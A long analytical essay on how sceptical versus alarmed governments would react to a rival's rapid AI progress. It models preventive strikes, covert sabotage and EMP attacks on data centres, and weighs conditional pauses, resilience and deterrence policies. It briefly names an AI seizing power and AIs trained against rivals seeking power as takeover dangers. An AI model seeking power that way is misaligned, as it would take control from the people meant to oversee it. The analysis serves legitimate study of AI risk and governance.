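Arnold worries that Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and sabotage a harmless project, or might miss a new kind of model and do nothing. A sceptical government will rarely make the first mistake but will often make the second.

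R1 supports Arnold's argument less than it seems to, because DeepSeek published it. The episode shows that outsiders can miss work in progress, but not how long they would miss a project that stayed secret. Delaney is more optimistic about detection. He doubts that American companies could keep Chinese spies from following their technical work, and says a sudden jump in ability would be surprising after years of fairly steady progress. But he concedes that predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology is far harder than stealing its plans. A sceptical government could understand an American project accurately and still misjudge its effects.

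### Days, months or years

How much a late change of mind matters depends on how long an intelligence recursion lasts. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 described a fast takeoff as lasting minutes, hours or days. At that speed even a frightened government could hardly respond, so its earlier doubts would make little difference. If takeoff lasts years, a doubting government has a good chance of changing its mind in time. Doubt does the most harm if the recursion takes months, as Hendrycks expects.

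Suppose a sceptical government needs three months to notice a recursion, four to accept what it means and one to order and carry out an attack. It would strike after eight months. A government that already feared recursions wouldn't need the four months to accept the danger, so it would strike after four. Both governments would act in time if the recursion took 18 months, but only the one that already feared recursions would if it took six.

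Forecasts of when such a recursion could begin changed substantially during 2026. In February, a researcher at METR, a US nonprofit that tests AI models, published a simple model that put 99 percent automation of AI research at around 2032, according to METR's *Notes*. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given it only even odds of arriving before 2029. If people who study the question full time can change their forecasts that much in three months, a cabinet that has barely considered it can't be expected to change its mind before they do.

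Even if AI research is automated early, progress afterwards could be slow. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects full automation of AI research sooner than he did before. But he thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow recursive improvement later, so an intelligence explosion is "far from inevitable". A gradualist could accept that AI will do all AI research by the end of 2027 and still expect rivals to have years to respond.

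### Striking now or waiting for proof

A doubtful rival can attack on weak evidence or wait for better evidence, by which time an attack may work less well. Take a rival that sees a 30 percent chance of domination (p = 0.3), a loss of 100 if it happens (V), and a missile strike that removes half the risk (s = 0.5) at a cost of 10 (C). Striking now is worth

0.3 × 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 5.

Now suppose the rival can wait until it knows for certain whether the project will lead to domination. In 70 percent of cases it will learn that it won't, and will never pay for the strike. In the other 30 percent it strikes late. If a late strike still removes 0.4 of the risk, waiting is worth

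0.3 × (0.4 × 100 − 10) = 9,

which is better than striking now. If a late strike removes only 0.2, waiting is worth 0.3 × (20 − 10) = 3, and the rival should have struck at once. The two choices are equal when the late strike removes about 0.27 of the risk.

This break-even point rises with the rival's belief. At p = 0.6, a late strike has to remove at least 0.43 of the risk for waiting to be better, while at p = 0.25 it only has to remove 0.20. Below p = 0.20, the rival would not launch missiles now anyway. A government with more doubt will therefore let its attack weaken further while it waits, and the governments that change their minds last will have the weakest attacks left by then.

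It is optimistic to assume that the rival will know for certain which projects are dangerous. If proof arrived in time in only half of the truly dangerous cases, the value of waiting would fall from 9 to 4.5, slightly less than the value of striking now. If the rival instead recognised every real danger but also attacked half of the harmless projects by mistake, waiting would still be worth 9 − 0.7 × 0.5 × 10 = 5.5. With these numbers, missing half of the real dangers is worse for the rival than attacking half of the harmless projects. This supports Arnold's view that failing to detect a real threat is the graver error for the state that feels threatened, although for everyone else a false alarm means a war over a harmless project.

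The rival could also try covert sabotage while it waits. If that removes a tenth of the risk at a cost of 0.3, it is worth 2.7 immediately. A late strike on the remaining risk is worth 0.27 × 30 = 8.1, so the combination is worth 10.8, more than waiting alone. But sabotage may alert the developing state. If that state then protected its project so well that a late strike removed only 0.2 of the risk, the combination would be worth 2.7 + 0.27 × 10 = 5.4, so the rival would have done better just to wait.

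### What would weaken a late strike

The share of risk that a strike removes depends mostly on how concentrated the target is. If a project runs on four equal data centres and a rival can destroy two, the strike removes half the computing power. If the same chips were spread evenly over forty sites, destroying two would remove a twentieth. But Delaney notes that computing is still very centralised, and that dispersing or hardening it would take so much time and money that China might catch up meanwhile. A strike would therefore probably keep much of its effect on computing power for the next year or two.

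Cyber defences could improve much faster than physical fortifications. AI models that find flaws in other people's software can also find them in the developing state's own, so a leading project gets better tools for protecting itself as it advances. A rival government that doubts the project would bring decisive advantage is most willing to use covert cyberattacks. By the time it is convinced, those attacks may no longer work, leaving it with missile strikes.

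A strike may also come too late because the model has already been trained. Bombing a data centre destroys chips and interrupts training, but a trained model is a file, and its owners can keep copies elsewhere. The rival would then have to destroy every large collection of chips that could run the copies.

One attack would be hard to defeat by dispersal. Delaney describes nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse could damage electronics and power grids across the United States and set AI back by years. Suppose such an attack halved the risk, but the danger of nuclear war counted as a loss of 40. The threshold would then be 40/(0.5 × 100) = 0.80. No sceptic would consider the attack, but a government that had just become certain of domination might, if every less dangerous option had stopped working.

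### What outsiders could see in 2026

The evidence most likely to trouble a gradualist began to appear in 2026. On November 5, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the assessment and had access to internal data and about 15 employees. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, they tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from growing over the next year. AP (2026) reported the main finding the same day, so foreign governments could learn of it without spying.

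Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of the overall pace of AI progress implies a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. AI improves through more computing power and better methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so labour must become four to nine times as productive (2² to 3²). Cotra guesses that the multiple is now about ten, because the easy discoveries are made first. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

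Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Because expectations count, Anthropic could meet the threshold even if progress had not doubled. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra reads METR's report as a sign that the company already had.

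Anthropic has also shared a graph of the share of its research tasks at each level of automation over time. Lifland and colleagues estimate that if the trend continues, AI will be able to replace a company's human researchers in late 2027, even without accounting for AI speeding up the work further. According to Cotra, Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models already make them about twelve times as productive.

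In November OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before the later stages of training. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

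### What a sceptic could reasonably infer

A sceptical official has reasonable explanations for most of this. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if it includes other companies' models. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models had a similar doubling in 2024, when the company began training models to reason at length. Anthropic's models did not speed up then, so their doubling may be the same one-off gain arriving a year later. Nostalgebraist argues that the frontier is not moving four times as fast as before 2024, as it should be if AI assistance had caused a second doubling on top of the first.

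Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also links an acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, but it found no acceleration on one of its four measures. That test gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the tasks on which companies have recently trained them. Perhaps progress has accelerated mainly on the kinds of tasks companies train models to do.

The loss data have an innocent explanation too. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, and that when it solved the problem in early 2026, it benefited all at once from two years of ordinary human research and unused computing power. Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability, so a rival watching only loss could miss gains. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about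 the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because o3 had more of the later training.

A government might track revenue instead, since companies find it harder to hide. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that revenue at leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so much of the apparent acceleration came from Anthropic becoming a larger share of the total.

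These explanations are plausible, but a sceptic should still become less confident. Suppose an official sees a 20 percent chance of a recursion in the near future and a 25 percent chance that a recursion would lead to domination, so p = 0.05. The official thinks evidence like METR's would appear 80 percent of the time if a recursion were coming and 40 percent of the time if it weren't. Out of 100 cases, the evidence would appear in 48, and 16 of those would involve a recursion. Seeing it therefore raises the official's estimate of a recursion to 33 percent and p to about 0.08. In the running example, that is far below the 0.20 threshold for missiles, but it would justify more spies and better defences.

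### What the companies withhold

Outsiders have to draw these inferences from the weaker evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A foreign government would want that material both to speed up its own AI development and to judge the danger. Unreleased models rule out the view that progress has been steady apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looks only at public models could still make a case for it. He also suggests that Congress subpoena the full report, so American lawmakers may know little more than foreign ones.

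An accurate public statement can still be too reassuring. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. One of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. A foreign analyst who read only the public version could not have known how close the estimate was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

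By the time METR published its estimate, the faster progress had been under way for about a year. If outsiders learned of a recursion with the same delay, one lasting months would be over before they heard of it. Better tests may not eliminate this delay, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that testers have growing trouble measuring the abilities that matter here.

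Companies have started to share a little more about their models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that publishing the loss figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Anthropic responded in December with its own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which calls such disclosures rare. These disclosures came from companies that were calling for a slower race, and a state bidding for dominance would have no reason to do the same.

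### Bargaining, panic or resignation

If the rival is convinced early that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage, the two states can bargain. Delaney thinks a China frightened enough to sabotage American AI would probably also accept limits on its own AI in return for an American slowdown. The rival would have time to issue warnings, back them with small attacks and wait for an answer. But it would first have to persuade the developing state that its alarm was genuine, after years of saying that a few months' lead didn't matter.

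Even then, the delay would make deterrence harder, because a threat that might have kept the project from starting may not stop it near the end. In the earlier example of a race worth 100, with a project that costs 30 and an attack certain to destroy it, the developing state holds back once it sees a 70 percent chance of attack. But if it has already spent the 30, stopping won't recover it. Continuing is then worth 100 − 100q, where q is the chance of attack, and this stays above zero unless an attack is certain.

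If the rival is convinced late but an attack still has some effect, it is likely to panic. In the earlier missile example, the rival loses 10 by striking and 100 if it is dominated. Once it is certain of domination, a strike is worthwhile if it removes more than a tenth of the risk. If the strike removes 0.2 of the risk, the rival gains 20 − 10 = 10, so it attacks even though it will probably be dominated anyway. It also has no time for the milder steps of escalation that MAIM's defenders rely on to give warning. The developing state, which had thought its rival was sceptical, would be attacked after months of calm. Arnold adds that when each side expects the other to strike at the first sign of a breakthrough, each is tempted to strike first. A sceptical rival has no such reason to strike first until it changes its mind.

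When a strike would remove less than a tenth of the risk, even a rival that is certain superintelligence would bring decisive advantage gains nothing from striking. It could try to steal the technology instead. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for an AI researcher built in the near future, and maybe the model itself. Otherwise the rival would have to rely on its nuclear weapons and hope that the leader showed restraint. It could accept this if Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, but if he is wrong, it might consider an electromagnetic pulse attack.

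| When the rival is convinced | Share of risk a missile strike still removes | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Near 0.5 | Warnings and bargaining, with a chance of a joint slowdown |
| Late | Between 0.1 and 0.27 | A hurried attack that probably fails |
| Too late | Below 0.1 | Theft, reliance on nuclear weapons, or a desperate nuclear attack |

If the recursion lasts months, a hurried attack seems a greater danger than the rival giving up on stopping the project. Nobody can move most of a country's AI chips into bunkers that quickly, so the data centres would still be there to attack when the rival understood what was happening.

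### Ambiguity or speed

Two contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues disagree about what makes this period dangerous. Sarah Kreps, who studied nuclear strikes with Fuhrmann, blames a long stretch of ambiguity in which states don't know what their rivals can do. Such uncertainty lasted from 1945 to 1962 for the United States and the Soviet Union, who went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She would rather see AGI arrive quickly, if states can follow its progress, and thinks AGI could then help leaders foresee how a crisis might escalate. Miles Brundage blames speed, because AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months, while the superpowers, he writes, needed many years of theory, diplomacy and military contacts to reach a fairly stable balance. Companies in a hurry also cut corners, and he notes that outside testers now often get days or weeks with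 a new model, whereas some companies used to hold models back for months.

Much of the dispute depends on how much haste raises the annual risk of war. If a decade of ambiguity carries a 2 percent risk each year, the total risk is about 18 percent. Compressing the race into two years reduces that total only if the annual risk stays below about 10 percent. Kreps is therefore right if haste makes each year less than about five times as dangerous; otherwise Brundage is.

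Brundage's argument is the stronger one when the rival is sceptical. Ambiguity is dangerous when a frightened government assumes the worst about what it doesn't know, but a sceptic assumes something ordinary and leaves the project alone. A long ambiguous period also gives a sceptic years to learn that it was wrong, whereas in a short one it finds out near the end, when it has the least time to bargain and the most reason to attack at once. The forecasts of November 2026 are also much closer to Brundage's than to Kreps's. In 2025 Brundage expected AI to do almost any valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, while Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away.

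Kreps also assumes that governments and competitors can see test results, the scale of training runs and other signs of progress. She acknowledges that a state that is open about its progress while its opponent isn't may put itself at a disadvantage. That disadvantage grows as the race gets faster and closer, so the speed she recommends may lead states to give up the openness that was supposed to make it safe.

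## Which policies work when the two powers believe different things

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that governments "have to already believe in MAIM for MAIM to work". People who want to prevent a race or a war can try to spread that belief before a crisis does, and can also look for policies that a sceptical government would accept for its own reasons.

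### Persuading the rival that the danger is real

Delaney lists making China more aware of the risks of racing to superintelligence as an option for people who prefer MAIM to an American race. Briefings and meetings between scientists cost little, but Beijing may not trust American warnings. It has already dismissed one American executive's warnings as fear-mongering, and a country that is behind has good reason to be suspicious when the country ahead says the technology is too dangerous to pursue. Chinese scientists would find it harder to dismiss test results that they could reproduce on their own models.

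Someone who wants restraint should warn governments mainly that nobody could control a superintelligence. A government that comes to believe superintelligence would bring decisive advantage has a reason to stop the foreign project, but an equally good reason to build its own. If it instead comes to believe that control is impossible, it will see its own project as dangerous too.

A campaign to raise a rival's estimate of the probability of domination could be worse if it partly succeeds than if it fails. In the running example, the rival makes no attack if its estimate is below 0.03, prefers covert sabotage up to about 0.24, and prefers missiles above that. Raising its estimate from 0.02 to 0.15 would start a round of sabotage that the developing state could absorb, so the campaign would make the rival more hostile without deterring anyone.

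Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, recommends nearly the opposite. He advises a leader with an insecure rival to avoid overselling what AGI could do for its armed forces. He admits that Washington has little influence here compared with companies that promote AGI to attract investment.

It is also unclear which government would want to persuade China that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage, because a US government that intends to race wants China to stay calm, and one that intends to hold back can do so without a Chinese threat of sabotage. Researchers and nonprofits may have to do the persuading, or US officials who hope that a frightened China will restrain their successors.

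### Moving the red line back to chips

Abecassis of MIRI prefers a red line on chip manufacture or large data centres because these are much easier for outsiders to see than automated research and come long before a recursion. He accepts that such a line would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

A visible line makes monitoring easier, but somebody still has to enforce it. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 2 percent chance that a new data centre will lead to domination, and counts domination as a loss of 100 and the consequences of a missile strike as a loss of 10. A strike that halved the risk would be worth only 0.02 × 0.5 × 100 = 1. Even a government that worried about superintelligence in general might put the chance that low for one building at an early stage. China also wants more chips, and a limit on making them could leave it permanently behind.

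Enforcement need not involve force, though. Washington restricted chip sales to China without needing Beijing to agree with it about takeoff. Trade controls cost far less than missile strikes and also serve ordinary commercial and military aims, so even a government that doubts takeoff may use them. They only work for a state that controls something the other needs, and China would need similar control over American supplies to enforce the same limits.

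A treaty might give sceptical governments another reason to act. Abecassis recalls a 2023 article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, called for an international moratorium on frontier AI whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. A government that doubted that a particular data centre was dangerous might still enforce the moratorium to keep the treaty from collapsing, but it would have to sign the treaty first.

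The limit would also have to fall over time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that chips and algorithms keep improving, so developers will eventually be able to surpass today's best models without big data centres. If the computing needed to train a given model falls threefold each year, a limit of 100,000 chips must drop to about 11,000 after two years and 1,200 after four to block the same model. Each cut would ban smaller, more ordinary-looking facilities, and the sceptic would have to be willing to enforce each one.

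### Inspections and agreements that need no shared forecast

Two governments can agree on how many chips a building contains even if they disagree about what those chips will lead to. Delaney recommends verification research to both supporters and opponents of MAIM, because it would give states the option of enforcing a pause or limit later. A sceptic could also support the research, since it commits nobody to a pause.

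*Against racing to AGI* distinguishes verification, which shows whether a state is keeping an agreement, from enforcement, which penalizes states for breaking it. The paper finds few concrete proposals for enforcement that would be strong enough, and mentions severe economic sanctions as a baseline.

Inspectors may also see too much. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, say that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses are almost indistinguishable, so inspections thorough enough to catch cheating could reveal algorithms, training data and military weaknesses. A fast follower might welcome this because its inspectors would learn some of what it hoped to copy, and the leader would resist for the same reason.

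Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example by requiring distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks. Companies might join to charge governments higher prices or to keep access to valuable markets. The cartel could suit a government that expects gradual progress and worries about drones and cyberweapons. But it would do little about an intelligence recursion, which could happen inside a commercial laboratory on systems the cartel classed as civilian.

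A conditional agreement could deal with a recursion more directly. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* describes a domestic US version. The government would first set a threshold at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks, and would apply incentives to companies only if the research passed it. Two states could sign a treaty of the same form, and their disagreement would make it easier to sign.

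Suppose each state would lose 40 from a pause. A sceptic that sees a 5 percent chance of reaching the threshold expects to lose only 0.05 × 40 = 2 by signing an agreement to pause if the threshold is reached, compared with the full 40 from an immediate pause. It might accept the conditional agreement in return for a modest concession on chips. A state that thinks a recursion is likely would get a pause in the cases it fears.

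The treaty would run into trouble as the leading state neared the threshold. METR's estimates of Anthropic's speed-up were above two with some methods and below two with others, so if a treaty had set its threshold at two, states would have disagreed about whether anyone had crossed it. The leading state would also have the most to gain from breaking its promise when it was near the threshold. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing power unilaterally, which would at least give a state its own evidence in such a dispute.

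### Protecting, threatening and reassuring

Mueller takes the opposite perspective from MAIM and asks how a state developing the technology could avert a preventive attack. He suggests protecting the project, threatening retaliation, and reassuring or rewarding the potential attacker.

A state can protect its project by intercepting attacks, hiding or hardening the targets, and keeping spare capacity, including in allied countries. These measures are in place before the rival decides anything, so they work whatever it believes. But the state has to pay for most of them in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever remains exposed. Mueller adds that even strong defences give an opponent little reason to hold back if it would lose almost nothing by attacking.

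Covert sabotage by a doubtful rival is close to that case. In the running example, a rival at p = 0.05 gains from covert sabotage if it removes more than 6 percent of the risk. At 6 percent, the benefit of 0.06 × 0.05 × 100 equals the sabotage's cost of 0.3. Defences that cut the share of risk removed from 10 percent to 7 percent would therefore not stop the attacks.

Retaliation should work better against this rival because its net gain from covert sabotage is only 0.2. A 10 percent chance that the victim traces the attack and does harm of 4 in return is an expected loss of 0.4, which is enough to deter it. A rival at p = 0.6 gains 20 from a missile strike and 5.7 from covert sabotage, so the expected punishment for a strike would have to exceed 14.3 just to make it switch to sabotage.

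The threat of retaliation then depends heavily on tracing the attacker. Mueller considers better attribution plainly desirable, since it strengthens that threat without endangering a state that hasn't attacked. He is less keen on retaliating only against the attacker's own AI, because a state that is losing the race might willingly lose its weaker AI to destroy the leader's stronger one.

Reassurance is meant to make peace more attractive than attack, through joint development, shared technology or greater openness. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that entered a disastrous war out of desperation, and thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss might feel similarly. But reputations change slowly and a state can withdraw its favours, so he prefers continuing benefits that depend on good behaviour. Access to American models could be one such benefit, and a fast follower would have something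 to lose by attacking.

A rival that doubts superintelligence would bring decisive advantage does not yet need reassurance that it will survive. It may still be worth offering some now, because the rival could change its mind quickly, and regular trade and inspections would be hard to establish during a panic.

### Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium

Under Mazarr's proposed strategy, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He does not expect the promise to be enough, because the two countries trust each other too little. He would add better intelligence about foreign AI and about accidents, and enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind. The main part of the strategy is resilience, which includes much stronger cybersecurity, disaster recovery and training for the public, as well as dispersed and defended data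 centres.

The strategy depends on its own forecast. Mazarr expects superintelligence to come in many small steps and to arrive in some fields long before others, so no single moment will offer absolute dominance. Along the way he expects separate dangers, such as a terrorist's pathogen, an attack on critical infrastructure or an AI that causes harm on its own. Chinese officials' stated fears are much closer to these dangers than to an American superweapon that could disarm China, so Beijing could accept most of the strategy without changing its views.

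A doubtful rival would also give up little today by promising not to attack. At p = 0.05, the covert sabotage it forgoes is worth only 0.2. But the right to strike later would be worth 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 in the earlier example of waiting for proof, where a late strike gains 30 if the danger is real. The rival might therefore insist on an exit clause, or sign and intend to break the promise if it became frightened, and in either case the promise would hold only while the rival remained doubtful.

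Mazarr accepts that a single profound threshold could change both countries' thinking, and calls the rest of the strategy "shock absorbers". Resilience would still help if he were wrong about takeoff, but it might not be enough against an opponent several years ahead. His advice to avoid falling decisively behind would also restart the race if both governments followed it and each overestimated the other's progress.

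### Preparing to ride out a rival's lead

In their AGI Rideout strategy, published in April 2026, Frelinger and Mueller propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop counters to an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as these evolve. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes and to keep as many long-term options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it. Frelinger and Mueller took inspiration from the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War.

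An unsigned review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), describes a Strategic AI Response Agency that would help develop countermeasures quickly, and a National Intelligence Center for AI that would look for dangerous military uses of AI abroad.

Of these policies, Rideout depends least on the rival's beliefs, because the United States could carry it out alone. A rival could also adopt it. A country that is behind may find it attractive to prepare for the leader's success instead of trying to prevent it. Fearon's decoys and air gaps amount to a rideout strategy for nuclear forces.

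Whether a sceptical government would adopt Rideout depends on its cost. The preparations in the earlier example cost only 0.1, so almost any government would find them worthwhile. The *Analytical Evaluation Report* questions RAND's description of Rideout as "relatively low-cost", citing duplicated infrastructure, new agencies and engineers diverted from other work. If the cost were 2, the threshold probability would rise from 0.005 to 0.10, and a government that put the probability at 0.05 would decline.

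Some of the spending would pay for itself by protecting against criminals and accidents. Jackson (2026) goes further in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, arguing that resilience should be a core part of a competitive AI strategy. That argument might persuade a finance minister who does not believe in decisive advantage.

The review also finds a contradiction in Frelinger and Mueller's argument. They criticise MAIM for assuming that states can tell when a competitor is close to AGI, yet they rely on intelligence to spot dangerous applications in time. The review's objection is weak for weapons that somebody has to build and test, such as a network of undersea sensors, because the work leaves traces. It is much stronger for cyberweapons, which may leave no traces until somebody uses them.

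A fast takeoff is the more serious problem. If a recursion produced new threats faster than the United States could counter them, riding it out might "merely postpone strategic irrelevance", in the review's words. Rideout therefore suits a government that expects a gradual takeoff or a short lead, while one that expects neither would want a policy that slows the leader.

### The case against racing

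Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to AGI is a mistake even for the likely winner. They first accept, for the sake of argument, that AGI would bring decisive advantage, then describe five dangers. An AI might seize power, or its owners might use it to dominate everyone else. Fear of AGI might start a preventive war. Society might break down after a series of disruptions, or people might gradually hand their decisions over to machines. Getting AI to do what its designers intend would by itself remove only the first danger.

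Racing also makes safety research less useful. A test that finds a dangerous model helps only if the developer can then stop, which is hard when a competitor is close behind. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next replaces it.

The argument can be put as a game. Its authors begin with the payoffs as a supporter of racing sees them and then revise two of them:

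| What happens | Payoff to a state, according to supporters of racing | Payoff after the revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Only the other state races | 0 | 0 |

With the original payoffs, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The dangers of a race reduce each state's payoff from 2 to 1 when both race. Doubts about whether the winner would get a decisive advantage reduce the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3. The authors warn against putting much weight on the numbers beyond their order, but they do show what the rival must believe for the argument to work.

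Let r be the chance that the rival races. Under the revised payoffs, racing is worth 3(1 − r) + r = 3 − 2r, and holding back is worth 3 − 3r. If r is the same either way, racing is still slightly better. Holding back is better only if it cuts r by more than a third.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that racing would make the rival more likely to race, because it may convince the rival that racing is necessary. That seems plausible for a rival that doubts decisive advantage but watches what the leader does. If r is 10 percent when the United States holds back and 40 percent when it races, holding back is worth 2.7 and racing only 2.2. If the rival is so sceptical that r stays at 10 percent either way, racing is worth 2.8, slightly more than the 2.7 from holding back.

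Even this small advantage probably overstates the case for racing, because the revisions do not reduce a lone racer's payoff to reflect the danger of losing control of its AI. If that danger lowered the payoff from 3 to 2.5, racing against the unmoved sceptic would be worth 2.35, less than the 2.7 from holding back.

A sceptical rival would also value the outcomes of a race differently. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that losing is much less frightening if AI doesn't bring decisive advantage, since the loser can catch up. If the sceptic assigns itself a payoff of 2 when only the other state races and 1 when both race, it prefers to stay out. This makes it a good partner for mutual restraint, but it also puts little pressure on a leader who wants to race.

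The two philosophers prefer cooperation to deterrence. They think deterrence could delay progress but not permanently stop it. They are unsure whether it would make AI safer overall, partly because states might train their AIs to act against foreign rivals, and such AIs could be more inclined to seek power. They point out that hostile states cooperated during the Cold War, but don't discuss how likely today's governments are to do so. They therefore explain why both powers should want an agreement more convincingly than how the powers would reach one.

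### Where the policies conflict

For people who would rather see the United States race than accept MAIM, Delaney recommends hardening data centres, reassuring China and committing to severe retaliation. These measures closely match Mueller's three approaches to keeping the peace, so a rival could not easily tell whether they were meant to keep the peace or to prepare for a race.

Supporters of MAIM, such as Hendrycks and colleagues, would instead leave projects exposed to sabotage. Delaney's list of policies for MAIM supporters includes not pursuing level five of a five-level security scale, which would protect a company against the most capable states. *Against racing to AGI* puts AI companies at about level two or three and considers reaching level four or five within a few months very unlikely, so keeping projects vulnerable requires no action for now.

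Reaching security level five would protect models from sabotage and theft, but it could also frighten a rival that had tolerated the project because it expected to copy the results. A government that wants security without alarming its rival might upgrade while continuing to sell access to its models. It would still face a trade-off because, as Mueller writes, nobody can maximise both protection and vulnerability.

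Reassurance has a similar problem. In the earlier example of a race worth 100, where an attack also brings further harm of 150, racing is worth 100 − 200q, where q is the chance that the rival is convinced enough to attack. If reassurance lowers q from 0.6 to 0.3, war becomes less likely, but the value of racing rises from −20 to 40, which gives the developing state a reason to start.

The result is different if the developing state accepts limits that reduce its possible gain from 100 to 30. If an attack would still halve that gain and do further harm of 150, then at q = 0.3 racing is worth 30 − 0.3 × (15 + 150) = −19.5. A calm rival is much safer if the calm comes from limits the rival can check, because friendly words alone remove the deterrent but leave the possible gain at 100.

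### The choice for each government

For the developing state, the best policy depends on which outcome it most wants to avoid. If it mainly fears war, then protection, attribution and reassurance are useful whether or not its rival is frightened. But these measures don't stop it from losing control of its own AI. If it fears that more, it needs to limit itself, because it can't count on a sceptical rival to do so. Delaney recommends making AI risks more salient to the US government whatever one thinks of MAIM, and this doesn't depend on persuading Beijing.

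While the rival doubts the danger, it can maintain its nuclear forces, watch the leading project and sign conditional agreements, all at modest expense. It can also ask for chips or market access in return for promising not to attack, which it had little intention of doing anyway. It should not give up its ability to respond in exchange for assurances it cannot check, since its doubts might turn out to be wrong.

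| Policy | Why the developing state might want it | What a doubtful rival would probably do | If the rival becomes convinced later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings about decisive advantage | To restrain its own companies or successors | Suspect a trick, or start racing | It may race or attack sooner |
| Red line on chips | To slow both sides visibly | Refuse to enforce it by force | It can enforce the line only if it still has the means |
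| Conditional pause | To stop a recursion on both sides | Sign for a modest concession | It has an agreed demand to make |
| Promise not to attack | To lower the risk of war | Sign, but keep a way out | It may break the promise |
| Hardening and dispersal | To survive an attack | Mostly tolerate it | Its strikes remove less of the risk |
| Rideout | To survive the other's lead | Copy the cheaper parts | It has an alternative to attacking |

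The conditional pause and Rideout complement each other. The pause might prevent a recursion if the two governments can agree on how to measure one. If they can't, or if one of them cheats, Rideout still helps, because a rival that has spent several years on decoys, secure communications and cyber defences has less reason to launch missiles as soon as it discovers the danger.
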